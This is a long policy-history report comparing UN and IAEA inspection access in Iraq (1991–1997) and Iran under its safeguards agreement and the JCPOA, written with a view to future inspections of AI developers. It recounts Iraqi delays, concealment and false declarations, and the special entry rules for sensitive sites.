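# Disputed inspector access in Iraq and Iran, and what it implies for inspecting AI developers

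## The two inspection systems and their rights of access

Arms inspectors can see only what a government lets them see. From 1991 to 1998, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for weapons it had to give up after losing the Gulf War, and Iraq repeatedly delayed them, shut them out or bargained over the terms of entry. In 2015, the negotiators of a nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), tried to prevent such standoffs with a procedure meant to settle any dispute over entry within 24 days. These access disputes are disagreements over whether, when or how inspectors may enter a place, see records or question people. A similar dispute would arise if an international body asked to inspect a company developing advanced artificial intelligence and the company's government refused. Iraq and Iran are natural precedents for that case, although they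 admitted inspectors on very different terms.

### Iraq: inspection as a condition of the ceasefire

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a military coalition drove it out early the next year. On 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of a formal ceasefire. Iraq had to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, give up any nuclear weapons work, and declare within fifteen days what it held and where. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it issue binding orders. Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April, and United Nations records show that the Council then confirmed the ceasefire was in effect. Because the ceasefire depended on Iraq's acceptance of these terms, a refusal of access could call it into question. When Iraq kept inspectors out of a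 ministry in July 1992, the Council's president called it a "material and unacceptable breach" of the resolution, according to the United Nations chronology of the inspections.

The Council gave the chemical, biological and missile work to a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). UNSCOM could also designate additional locations for both bodies to inspect. That power matters because the distinction between declared and undeclared places is important in both Iraq and Iran. A declared place is one the state has reported as part of the activity under inspection. A state may leave a place undeclared because nothing relevant is there or because it wants to hide what is.

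The resolution did not list the inspectors' powers. UN officials listed them in a proposed exchange of letters, which they sent to Baghdad on 6 May 1991. The former UNSCOM inspector Jonathan Tucker recounts in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996) that Iraq first rejected the proposal as an infringement of its sovereignty and accepted it only under heavy pressure, including an implied threat of renewed military action.

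The letters, which the United Nations (1991) printed in its *Juridical Yearbook*, gave UNSCOM's staff "unrestricted freedom of movement without advance notice" and access to any site, above or below ground. Inspectors could visit any number of sites at the same time. They could copy records, remove relevant items, conduct interviews, take aerial photographs and send samples abroad for analysis. They had to identify the site and name the chief inspector when an inspection began, but they did not have to warn Iraq beforehand.

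This list did not cover vehicles, which became a problem within weeks. In June 1991 inspectors tried to intercept Iraqi vehicles carrying equipment for enriching uranium, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep them away. On 15 August the Council adopted *Resolution 707* (1991), which demanded access to means of transportation as well as to areas, facilities, equipment and records. It also ordered Iraq to stop concealing, moving or destroying anything connected with the banned programmes, to disclose them fully and to allow inspection flights over the whole country.

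The Council's *Resolution 715* of 11 October 1991 approved plans for long-term monitoring after disarmament, with no end date. UNSCOM kept its power to designate sites, and Iraq had to accept whichever inspectors UNSCOM chose. Iraq called the plans unlawful and did not accept them until November 1993.

The Council gave Iraq no say in settling disagreements over what could be inspected. In September 1991, while Iraqi officials were detaining an inspection team over a set of documents, the Council's president stated that UNSCOM was the sole judge of which documents, sites and materials were subject to inspection. Tucker called the result the most intrusive international inspection regime ever implemented. He also noted its main practical weakness, that a right to go anywhere helps only inspectors who know where to go. UNSCOM sent Iraq's declarations to about 60 governments for comment, and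 some replied with intelligence on sites that Iraq had left out.

Iraq's reward for complying was to be allowed to export again. The Council had banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990. Under paragraph 22 of resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, mainly oil, would end once the Council had approved a programme of war compensation and agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. The paragraph provided no relief for partial progress. Because any of the five permanent members can veto a Council decision, one of them could keep the ban in place by refusing to agree that Iraq had finished. The drafters do not seem to have expected this to matter for long. They allowed 45 days to write a plan for disarming Iraq of its chemical, biological and missile arsenals and another 45 days to carry it out, but UNSCOM was still at work seven years later.

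### Iran: inspection by agreement

Iran's obligations began when it voluntarily ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1970. The treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection. Iran's basic safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), works much like a financial audit. Iran keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them against its own measurements to detect any diversion to weapons in good time.

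The agreement also protects the inspected state in ways that the letters of May 1991 did not. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must protect commercial secrets. Iran may keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises and have inspectors read them there. If Iran objects to an individual inspector, the IAEA must propose someone else.

A three-member arbitral tribunal can settle most disputes over what the agreement means, and its decisions bind both sides. But the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states, can call for urgent action without waiting for the arbitrators. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot rule out a diversion of nuclear material, it can report the matter to the Security Council, and no arbitrator can review that finding.

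Inspectors' access is weakest at places the government has not declared. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025), the basic agreement in practice confines them to declared facilities and activities. The Board has held since 1992 that agreements of this type authorise and require the IAEA to look for undeclared nuclear activity too. Iran has argued, in a statement that the monitoring website Iran Watch reproduces, that the IAEA has no duty to verify that undeclared material is absent and no right to demand access beyond the agreement. The IAEA can request a "special inspection", but its member states disagree about how far that right extends to places where there may be no nuclear material. The Congressional Research Service expects the Board to approve such a request more readily when the place is more closely linked to nuclear material.

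The issue became practical in August 2002, when an Iranian exile group revealed nuclear facilities that Iran had not reported. The IAEA's remedy was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that expands the information a state must supply and the places inspectors may visit. Under it, the IAEA can name any location outside the declared sites but must give at least 24 hours' notice (Congressional Research Service, 2017). According to Iran Watch's *A Comparison of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and the Additional Protocol*, the notice can be as short as two hours when inspectors already visiting a declared site ask to see another building there.

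Iran signed a Protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the terms voluntarily until February 2006, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, and resumed applying them in January 2016 as part of the JCPOA. On paper, the Protocol gave inspectors a far stronger right to visit undeclared places than the basic agreement did, but that right depended on Iran continuing to think the arrangement worthwhile.

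Under the JCPOA, the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to reduce its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,500 to roughly 6,000. It also agreed to give up 98% of its enriched uranium and, for 15 years, to hold no more than 300 kilograms, enriched to at most 3.67%. Weapons typically need about 90%. *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (Samore, 2015) estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, the Security Council ended the requirements of its earlier resolutions against Iran, and the United States and the European Union eased their sanctions. The parties also added the 24-day procedure for disputes over undeclared sites, in which a Joint Commission of eight members could decide by five votes.

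Iraq therefore had to finish disarming before it got sanctions relief, while Iran received relief early. The other parties to Iran's deal could threaten snapback, a mechanism that let one of them restore UN sanctions without a new Council vote in favour. Iran, in turn, had stated in the deal that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments. In February 2021, after the United States had restored its own sanctions, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Iraq also threatened to end cooperation, in 1994 and again in 1995, but no agreement gave it even an arguable right to do so.

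| | Iraq, 1991–1998 | Iran under the JCPOA, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The Security Council imposed the system after a military defeat | Iran negotiated it |
| Who designates a site | UNSCOM, for nuclear sites as well | The IAEA |
| Notice | None | 24 hours for an undeclared place; as little as 2 hours on a declared site |
| Who decides a dispute | UNSCOM, with the Council behind it | The Joint Commission; under the basic agreement, the IAEA's Board or three arbitrators |
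| What follows a refusal | Condemnation by the Council, continued sanctions, the threat of force | A report to the Security Council; the return of UN sanctions |
| How long the rights last | No end date | Basic agreement: as long as Iran stays in the NPT. Additional Protocol: no end date in the deal. 24-day procedure: 15 years |

### What inspectors ask for, and why a state might refuse

In December 1997 the Security Council's president said UNSCOM needed access to "all sites, records and individuals". Each kind of access serves a different purpose. Sites can hold equipment, material or traces of them. Records can show what happened before the inspectors arrived, including at sites they have never found.

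Inspectors had much broader rights to records in Iraq than in Iran. In Iraq they could copy any document relevant to their task. In Iran the IAEA's authority centres on nuclear material, and Mohamed ElBaradei, then its head, said in 2005 that it had no all-embracing mandate to look for "every computer study on weaponization". Weapons research that exists only as calculations is therefore a borderline case for the IAEA.

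People can explain what other evidence leaves out, and their absence from the record can also be a clue. Iraq declared that ten scientists had worked on its biological programme. Tucker reports that UNSCOM noticed the account contained no middle managers and eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians. But witnesses are the easiest source for a government to control. Iraqi escorts accompanied every site visit and videotaped the interviews, which probably discouraged candour. When the Council renewed the inspections in 2002, it demanded private access to witnesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003).

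A government with no banned weapons may still have reasons to refuse inspectors access or information, most obviously to protect military secrets. In 2008 Iran told the IAEA that answering some of its questions would expose information about conventional forces and missiles. The IAEA proposed ways to protect that information, but Iran still did not supply what the agency had asked for. The usual compromise is managed access, in which inspectors enter under agreed limits, such as covered equipment or closed rooms. Some governments reject even that in advance. The French diplomat François Nicoullaud wrote that Iran's Supreme Leader had forbidden his negotiators to accept unrestricted IAEA entry to military facilities.

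Rulers may also worry about their personal safety, because anyone who searches a palace learns its layout and something of its guard routine, which is useful to an air force. This worry was realistic in Iraq, where French, British and American aircraft bombed sites in January 1993. It is relevant to the eight palace compounds that Iraq later closed to inspectors.

UNSCOM was also open to suspicions of espionage, because it borrowed its experts from national governments, often from defence laboratories. Tucker conceded that national interests influenced the thinking of many of them, if only unconsciously. UNSCOM's high-altitude photographs came from an American U-2 aircraft. In October 1997 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM's American staff leave and that UNSCOM stop giving cover to what Iraq called a spy plane. Iran could have objected to individual inspectors through the ordinary procedure in its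 safeguards agreement. Iraq had no such procedure, so its objection became a confrontation with the Security Council.

Dignity is harder to weigh, but the inspectors acknowledged it in April 1994, when UNSCOM and the IAEA promised in a joint statement to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about "sovereignty, independence, security and dignity".

A guilty government can give all of these reasons too. Iraq invoked its sovereignty in 1991 while it hid an offensive biological weapons programme, which it did not admit until July 1995. A refusal is therefore poor evidence by itself, because innocent and guilty governments would explain it in much the same way.

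### Ten dates

- **15 May 1974:** Iran's basic safeguards agreement enters into force.
- **3 April 1991:** The Security Council adopts resolution 687, and Iraq accepts it three days later.
- **15 August 1991:** The Council demands unrestricted access and an end to concealment in resolution 707.
- **22 June 1996:** UNSCOM and Iraq complete talks that produce special entry rules for "sensitive sites".
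- **23 February 1998:** The UN Secretary-General and Iraq sign a memorandum that opens the eight presidential sites under special procedures.
- **October 1998:** Iraq ends its cooperation with UNSCOM.
- **August 2002:** An exile group reveals undeclared nuclear facilities in Iran.
- **14 July 2015:** Iran and six powers, together with the EU, announce the JCPOA.
- **23 February 2021:** Iran stops applying the Additional Protocol.
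- **September 2025:** UN sanctions on Iran return through snapback.

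## How Iraq delayed inspectors and hid evidence, 1991 to 1996

In May 1991 Iraq agreed to let inspectors into any site without warning. Over the next five years it admitted them to most of the sites they requested, but at a smaller number its officials delayed them for anywhere from three hours to more than two weeks.

| Site and date | Length of the delay | What happened meanwhile | What ended it |
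|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Ghraib barracks, 23–26 June 1991 | Three days | Iraq moved uranium-enrichment equipment elsewhere | High-level protests and a Security Council meeting |
| Fallujah military camp, 28 June 1991 | Guards refused entry at the gate | A convoy left by a rear exit; inspectors photographed it despite warning shots | Iraq declared its enrichment work on 7 July, under pressure from the Council |
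| Baghdad car park, 24–28 September 1991 | Four days, on the way out | Inspectors stayed with the documents they had seized | The Council's president threatened enforcement action |
| Ministry of Agriculture, July 1992 | 17 days by Tucker's count; 6 to 29 July in the United Nations chronology | Evidence consistent with the removal of items | A threat of military action, then agreed terms of entry |
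| Ministry of Irrigation, 8 March 1996 | More than 17 hours | Inspectors camped outside; they later found an incinerator burning | Terms agreed by telephone |
| Republican Guard training centre, 11 March 1996 | 12 hours | Unknown | Terms agreed by telephone |
| Two sites outside Baghdad, 14 March 1996 | About three hours each | Unknown | Iraq let the team in |
| Republican Guard site, 15 March 1996 | Four hours | Unknown | The team prepared to leave |

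### Waiting at the gate

The inspectors who came under fire in June 1991 were looking for magnets from calutrons, machines that use magnetic fields to separate out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), written by a former member of the IAEA's team for Iraq, describes the search. Just after the first inspectors left in May, aerial photographs showed Iraqis digging up the magnets, which were large metal discs, near the Tuwaitha nuclear centre and taking them away. The IAEA learned that Iraq had moved them to a barracks at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad. Iraqi officers turned the inspectors away on 23 and 25 June, and by the time they let the inspectors in, the equipment was gone.

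According to Tucker, American satellites then helped UNSCOM's headquarters follow the trucks to a military camp at Fallujah, and headquarters sent the location to the team over a secure link. The inspectors arrived without notice on 28 June. While some of them argued at the gate, two others climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. The Council's president said in a statement that day that Iraqi officers had ignored a request to keep all vehicles still. Two more inspectors drove after the convoy and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, some with their loads uncovered.

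The search at Abu Ghraib failed and the one at Fallujah succeeded, even though Iraq refused entry at both camps. Iraq had three days to clear the Abu Ghraib site but only minutes at Fallujah, where its cargo was also hard to hide. Some of the magnets were 4.5 metres across, and Thorne reports that when Iraq tried to blow some up, the metal was too thick for the explosives.

In September 1991, an IAEA team acting on intelligence entered two buildings in central Baghdad and found papers from Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi officials took some of the papers back. When the inspectors refused to give up a second set, the Iraqis would not let them leave the car park, and television cameras broadcast the scene. The Government of Iraq's *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991) complained that the team had exceeded its mandate by copying the personal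 files of industrial staff. Staff records were relevant evidence, because payrolls and organisation charts showed the inspectors how large the programme was, though a government might reasonably worry about a list of its weapons scientists in foreign hands.

When Iraq gave in and released the inspectors after four days, they left with a progress report on the design of an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to compress its nuclear material. They lost little evidence during the detention because they already had the papers. On 14 October Iraq acknowledged that it had done research on nuclear weapons.

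In July 1992, UNSCOM had information that Iraq's Ministry of Agriculture held archives on banned weapons, but Iraq delayed its inspectors' entry to the building. When the inspectors got in, they did not find the archives. According to the United Nations chronology, evidence from the building was consistent with the removal of items during the delay. This does not prove that anything was removed. UNSCOM's information may have been wrong, and the delay made that much harder to determine.

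Iraq again delayed inspectors in March 1996, when an UNSCOM team was searching for missile parts, launchers and boxes of documents. The team visited 14 sites and met significant delays at about a third of them. On 12 March the Security Council called Iraq's conduct a clear violation of its resolutions, but two more standoffs followed on 14 March. According to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996), Iraq opened the gate at the last site only when the team made clear that it was ready to abandon the inspection. UNSCOM would have reported an abandoned inspection to the Council as an outright refusal, which Iraq had reason to avoid because it wanted sanctions lifted.

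Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz gave practical reasons for the delays in a letter. Iraq's UN ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon (1996), forwarded it in *Letter dated 17 March 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*. The team had asked to enter the Ministry of Irrigation at nine on a Friday evening, during the weekend. Officials had to find the person in charge, fetch keys and agree how to search the building without exposing unrelated secrets. Aziz wrote that no team had asked to enter headquarters of this kind since the dispute of 1992, although 104 teams had worked in Iraq since then.

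Aziz also argued that Iraq could not have removed anything during the wait. More than 50 inspectors with 16 vehicles had surrounded the buildings, and UNSCOM's helicopters had photographed the site with only two breaks of 20 to 30 minutes for lack of fuel. This argument is fairly good for missiles and launchers, which would have needed trucks, but much weaker for documents. Inspectors found an incinerator burning inside the Ministry of Irrigation. Tucker reports that Hamdoon replied, "every building has some kind of smoke coming out". Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, admitted that if there had been incriminating documents, Iraq had probably destroyed them during the wait.

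These delays also hurt Iraq. UNSCOM reported that they had made it less confident that it could tell whether banned items had been at the sites when its team arrived. Finding a building empty could therefore no longer count in Iraq's favour, even if the building had always been empty.

Inspectors needed helicopters to reach remote sites, and Iraq delayed these flights by insisting on 15 hours' notice so that it could stand down its air defences. UNSCOM tried to hide its destination by naming a large block of airspace, but according to Tucker this still gave Iraq useful clues. Iraqi agents also bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms, tapped their telephones and placed informants in UNSCOM's Baghdad office. After 1992, surprise visits to suspect sites repeatedly found nothing. Tucker attributes this partly to the surveillance, since inspectors sometimes found that a site had already been cleared.

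### The decision to declare only part

UNSCOM came to believe that Iraq had planned much of this from the beginning. According to its account of Iraqi obstruction, which the United Nations published in 1999, the Iraqi presidency collected reports just after the war on the weapons Iraqi forces still held, and a high-level committee that included Aziz decided in the spring of 1991 to declare only some of them. UNSCOM never obtained the committee's minutes, but deduced the policy from a range of evidence, including the false declarations that followed.

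As UNSCOM reconstructed it, Iraq would hand over part of its stocks, mainly the least modern weapons, and keep the equipment and technical papers it needed to start again. It would hide its work on the nerve agent VX, its own production of long-range missiles and the existence of its offensive biological programme. According to an UNSCOM briefing on the website of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq held back two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons.

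The best documentary evidence of how officials carried out the policy is a progress report from al-Atheer, a plant for designing and building nuclear weapons. The report, which UNSCOM obtained in 1995, describes instructions from April 1991 to remove signs of the plant's real work, send documents to hiding places, alter the buildings, prepare cover stories and rehearse for UN inspections. Another UNSCOM briefing, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008), dates the instructions to 4 April. If that is right, the preparations began one day after the Council adopted its ceasefire terms and two days before Iraq accepted them.

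Inspectors found similar concealment at other sites. At Tuwaitha, Iraq had tested calutrons in a building, then razed it and covered the ground with earth. The first biological inspectors came to Salman Pak, a biological research site, in August 1991. Two weeks earlier, Iraqis had torn down buildings there that had survived the wartime bombing. They had also crushed a steel chamber for experiments with airborne germs, left it at a dump several kilometres away and burned large quantities of documents. At other sites they painted floors to defeat sampling.

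Some traces were harder to remove. Iraq described a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya as a transformer factory, but Thorne recalls that inspectors noticed rows of identical electrical cabinets and a power supply far too big for such a factory. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project who had worked with calutrons studied photographs of the buildings and helped identify what Iraq had been doing there.

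### Destruction without records

The photographs taken at Fallujah upset the original plan. In 1996 Iraq admitted that it had formed a committee under Aziz on 30 June 1991, two days after the chase, to deal with the weapons and material it had kept. The committee decided to declare the nuclear programme and, according to UNSCOM, ordered the secret destruction of some of the other items Iraq was hiding.

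In July 1991, Iraqi units blew up missiles and warheads, buried the remains in the desert, and melted down other items. This broke the ceasefire terms, and Iraq said nothing about it until March 1992, when UNSCOM indicated that it had evidence of undeclared weapons. Iraq later said it had kept no written or visual record of the destruction because it had not expected to have to prove it to anyone. It also told UNSCOM that it had wanted to reduce its programmes and feared that revealing them would complicate matters and prolong the inspections.

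The secrecy prolonged them far more. UNSCOM checked each type of weapon with what it called a material balance, which is simple arithmetic:

weapons remaining = weapons made or imported − weapons used − weapons destroyed

Inspectors had to know how many weapons Iraq had destroyed to establish how many remained, so Iraq could hide things by exaggerating the destruction. In 1992 it declared destroying 89 missiles, but UNSCOM later established that the number was 83. The six extra missiles covered a gap in the accounts that Iraq would otherwise have had to explain. UNSCOM concluded in 1995 that Iraq had invented them to conceal undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missiles.

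Iraq also placed unrelated parts at sites where it had destroyed warheads, so that inspectors would think they had accounted for everything. UNSCOM's best check was to compare the dates Iraq gave with old aerial photographs. Iraq said that 15 missile warheads had reached Nibai on 8 July 1991 and that its forces had destroyed them there the next day, but a photograph from 9 July showed no warheads and no destruction. In another case, Iraqis led inspectors to the spots where they said they had destroyed missile launchers that July. UNSCOM marked the spots with crosses visible from the air, looked for the same spots in its photographs from the time, and found that nothing had happened there in July. Iraq, which had coached its witnesses in the July version for six years, then changed the date to October.

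Iraq did destroy many weapons, as it claimed, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies briefing. But some of the equipment it claimed to have destroyed had gone elsewhere, and UNSCOM traced one load to a private house.

Major Izzadin al-Majid was an officer in the Special Republican Guard, an elite force that protected the regime. In July 1991 his superiors ordered him to receive a shipment of tools and parts for making missile engines, and he hid it at his villa in Abu Ghraib. The Guard collected the shipment in March 1992, the month Iraq announced its secret destruction of weapons, and moved it elsewhere. Iraq did not report any of this, and UNSCOM learned of it from the major and others who took part.

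When UNSCOM asked about the villa, Iraq said the material had come from al-Alam, a dry riverbed north of Tikrit where ten truckloads of missile equipment had gone to be destroyed. Aerial photographs from the first week of July 1991 showed more than 100 vehicles there. The vehicles stayed until 18 July, and UNSCOM saw no sign of destruction until 22 July. UNSCOM searched government offices around Tikrit for records of the convoy and found none, but learned that convoys under the security services could pass through checkpoints without papers.

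The photographs prove that Iraq's account was wrong, and in July 1998 Iraqi officials conceded that they had spent the previous two years misleading UNSCOM about the destruction of engine parts. The photographs do not show what the other 90 or so vehicles were carrying. UNSCOM took the convoy as a sign that Iraq might have diverted much more than the villa's contents, a reasonable but unproven suspicion.

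### Hussein Kamel and the papers at the farm

UNSCOM had examined the secret destruction in 1992 and found Iraq's story partly consistent with the rest of its declarations. By the summer of 1995 it was close to declaring most of its work finished. In June its *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reported that UNSCOM had essentially completed its accounting of Iraq's long-range missiles, and that it was confident it had a good overall picture of the chemical weapons and that their essential elements were gone. It had supervised the destruction of more than 480,000 litres of chemical agents.

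The exception was biology, where UNSCOM had made progress using records that Iraq did not control. Foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, in 1988 alone. UNSCOM could account for only 22 tons. Iraq said that it had sent the rest to four regional clinics and that all four had burned down in riots. But Tucker reports that Iraq's hospitals had used less than 200 kilograms of such material a year. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme, but still denied that it had put any germs into weapons.

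Iraq tied this admission to sanctions. Aziz had said in May that Iraq would discuss biology once inspectors reported that the missile, chemical and nuclear files were closed. In July President Saddam Hussein threatened to end all cooperation, and his foreign minister set a deadline of 31 August for progress on sanctions.

On 7 August Saddam's son-in-law, General Hussein Kamel, left Baghdad for Jordan. Kamel had run Iraq's banned weapons programmes for long periods and could tell the inspectors a great deal. Within a week Iraq withdrew its deadline and invited Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, back to Baghdad. Its officials said Kamel had hidden important information without the leadership's knowledge. On 17 August they admitted Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. They also disclosed that Iraq had made its own missile engines, and later acknowledged a larger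 VX programme.

UNSCOM's October *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes how the papers were found. On 20 August Ekeus complained publicly that Iraq had not handed over a single document to support its new account. As his team prepared to leave for the airfield, an Iraqi general asked them to stop on the way at the Haidar farm, which he said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, they found metal and wooden boxes of papers, microfilm, computer disks, videotapes and banned missile parts. UNSCOM later counted 150 crates from the farm and, after a first examination, estimated that they held well over half a million pages.

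Ekeus first questioned Kamel on 22 August, two days after the visit to the farm. By then Iraq had already disclosed its most important secrets, presumably because it expected Kamel to reveal them to UNSCOM.

According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons and missiles, but had kept two launchers and the blueprints and moulds for making more missiles. A Major Ezzeddin, evidently the officer with the villa, joined the meeting and confirmed that he had hidden two moulds until 1992. Kamel had just broken with the regime and promised to work against it, so he had little reason to claim falsely that the weapons were gone. Searches after the 2003 invasion also found no stockpiles. But he was not right about everything. He could not recall any renewed production of chemical weapons before the Gulf War, although Iraq later declared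 two failed batches of VX from 1990. He dismissed as a joke the suggestion that he had hidden the papers at his farm.

Other evidence also suggests that the concealment was not one man's plot. Iraqi officials told UNSCOM that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had ordered weapons sites to pack their important documents for the security services, which collected them without giving receipts. The farm's manager said that officers of the Special Security Organization, which UNSCOM later placed at the centre of the concealment, had taken over the farm about ten days before the inspectors came. Aerial photographs showed that several shipping containers had left shortly before the visit. The crates contained no files from the defence ministry or the headquarters of the arms industry, and no records showing which production techniques Iraq had mastered. UNSCOM concluded that someone had sorted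 the papers first.

The disclosures undermined UNSCOM's favourable findings because they rested partly on false Iraqi declarations. Inspectors had checked the 1992 account against wreckage that Iraq had arranged and witnesses it had coached, so a match was weaker evidence than it seemed. In October UNSCOM reported that it had no firm basis for a reliable count of Iraq's missiles, four months after calling that count essentially complete.

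UNSCOM also learned that banned work had continued under inspection. In 1993 and 1994, Iraqi engineers tried to copy the gyroscopes that guide Scud missiles, using staff and facilities that UNSCOM was monitoring. In November 1995, after Iraq had promised full openness, Jordan intercepted a shipment of missile guidance parts bound for Iraq. UNSCOM recovered similar parts from the Tigris, where Iraqis involved in buying them had reportedly thrown them.

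### Inspecting the concealment system

UNSCOM had mainly looked for weapons, factories and documents, but it now also began to investigate the people who hid them. It reasoned that hiding so much for so long required several kinds of help, and it worked out which organisations could provide each kind. The arms industry had the technical knowledge, and the foreign intelligence service had experience of buying equipment through front companies. The Special Republican Guard had reliable drivers and vehicles, and aerial photographs from 1991 showed its vehicles moving nuclear equipment out of the IAEA's reach. UNSCOM judged that the Special Security Organization directed the concealment.

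Iraq refused to discuss concealment unless UNSCOM could disprove its claim that all concealment had ended in 1995. UNSCOM therefore decided to inspect the organisations themselves. The delays of March 1996 came during the first such inspection, and another round in June led to long standoffs and then to special entry rules for sensitive sites. In later inspections, UNSCOM regularly found files missing, rooms emptied and computers wiped.

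Evidence of concealment was hard to interpret because the units UNSCOM suspected also kept Saddam Hussein in power. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, identified the Special Republican Guard as both overseeing the concealment and protecting the regime. During the standoffs of June 1996, photographs from UNSCOM's U-2 aircraft showed vehicles leaving security compounds near presidential areas. UNSCOM took this as a sign of concealment, which it may have been, but Saddam's guards might well have moved people and papers for ordinary security reasons too. UNSCOM called the friction "in some ways understandable".

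In June 1998, Iraq put its objections to Security Council members in *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi, 1998). The presidential adviser Amir al-Saadi complained that UNSCOM had set up a special concealment section in 1996, after Iraq had handed over the hidden papers and ordered its staff to cooperate. He said the section had poisoned relations in every area of the work and violated Iraq's security and dignity. He also said each confrontation had produced another hostile Council resolution and helped build a case for American military strikes, and he believed UNSCOM had knowingly become involved in politics.

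He argued mainly that the searches had failed. He said the section had claimed that Iraq was hiding up to 25 missiles and perhaps an imported nuclear bomb, and had sent inspectors to farms, a church and a monastery, where they found nothing.

Al-Saadi did not mention that Iraq was still changing its account of 1991, or the guidance parts of November 1995, which gave UNSCOM good reason to doubt that the deception had stopped. But his complaint about the results had some merit. In its briefing in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection, UNSCOM called its inspections of the concealment system inconclusive and acknowledged that they had done considerable political damage. It blamed Iraq's delays for much of this. That explanation is plausible, but it also meant that an empty site could never settle the argument, because Iraq might have moved the evidence or there might have been none.

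UNSCOM thought documents could help resolve the impasse. It repeatedly asked for the orders behind the secret destruction, the minutes of the high-level committee and the report of Iraq's own investigation into the Haidar farm. Iraq answered that these papers did not exist, but UNSCOM did not believe it. Iraq had said much the same about its weapons records before August 1995.

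## Special rules for Iraq's sensitive and presidential sites

UNSCOM's search for the people who had hidden Iraq's weapons led it to the units that guarded Saddam Hussein, and Iraq began refusing outright to let inspectors into sites linked to those units. In June 1996 a team asked to inspect six sites, most of them linked to the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard, and Iraq kept it out of four. The Security Council demanded access on 12 June, but Iraq turned the team away again the next day.

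UNSCOM responded by conceding special entry rules for a small number of places. Within a month Iraq was claiming protection for places the rules did not cover, and by the end of 1997 it had declared a whole class of sites closed.

### The rules of June 1996

The Council sent UNSCOM's chairman, Ekeus, to Baghdad for talks with Aziz. Ekeus (1996) reported in *Lettre datée du 24 juin 1996* that Aziz spoke of a crisis of confidence and wanted guarantees for Iraq's sovereignty and security before inspectors entered ministries, state security sites and certain military installations. Ekeus offered to define special procedures for a very limited number of sites. In a joint statement on 22 June, which each side could later cite in its own favour, Iraq again promised immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access everywhere, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns.

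Ekeus issued the rules the same day. When a team reached a site, Iraq could declare it sensitive. Iraq then had to freeze all movement inside while the inspectors waited at the gate for a senior Iraqi official. Once he arrived, no more than four inspectors could go in. According to UNSCOM, Iraq applied the term "sensitive" to sites of the Republican Guard, the Special Republican Guard and three intelligence and security services.

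Ekeus later defended the arrangement to the Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the 2003 war. According to the inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, he conceded that the rules caused some delay but said UNSCOM kept control of the site because it could watch the exits from the ground and the whole compound from a helicopter. But watching from outside could not stop anyone inside from burning papers, as at the Ministry of Irrigation that March. Only the freeze could prevent that, and it depended on Iraqi good faith.

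According to a declassified US Department of Defense note, *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities*, Ekeus believed he had no other way to make Iraq comply, and he argued that the rules had secured Baghdad's commitment to inspections at any site. The United States and Britain disliked the rules. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, wrote that the Americans and some others saw them as limiting rights the Council had already established, and that Iraq saw them the same way.

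The first failure came within four weeks. On 16 July Iraq stopped a team on the road to a site, before the rules for entering it could help, and said the route crossed "presidential areas". Iraq stopped the team again on 18 July, and Ekeus ended the mission. Aziz then offered a visit in his presence, and on 21 July inspectors saw the place, a transport and communications site of the Special Republican Guard. Iraqi officials acknowledged that vehicle movements nearby might have looked suspicious, and said the vehicles had been carrying concrete pillars the size and shape of Scud missiles.

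In August Iraq blamed the trouble on confusion and misunderstandings, Ekeus told the Council in *Letter dated 3 September 1996 from the Executive Chairman* (1996). Aziz asked UNSCOM to suspend its concealment inspections temporarily, and Ekeus refused. The following June Iraq closed three more sites to inspectors, and its officials said the instructions came from the highest authority. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Aziz wrote that month that UNSCOM's facilities were serving as a cover for finding out how Iraq protected its leaders.

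### Fifty minutes in Baghdad

On 13 September 1997 a team looking for chemical and biological weapons arrived at a site that Iraq declared sensitive. An inspector in UNSCOM's helicopter saw vehicles moving inside, although Iraq was required to freeze movement there, and an Iraqi on board manhandled him as he tried to photograph them. The four inspectors who entered found evidence that someone had moved or removed documents. Two days later Iraq failed to freeze movement at another site.

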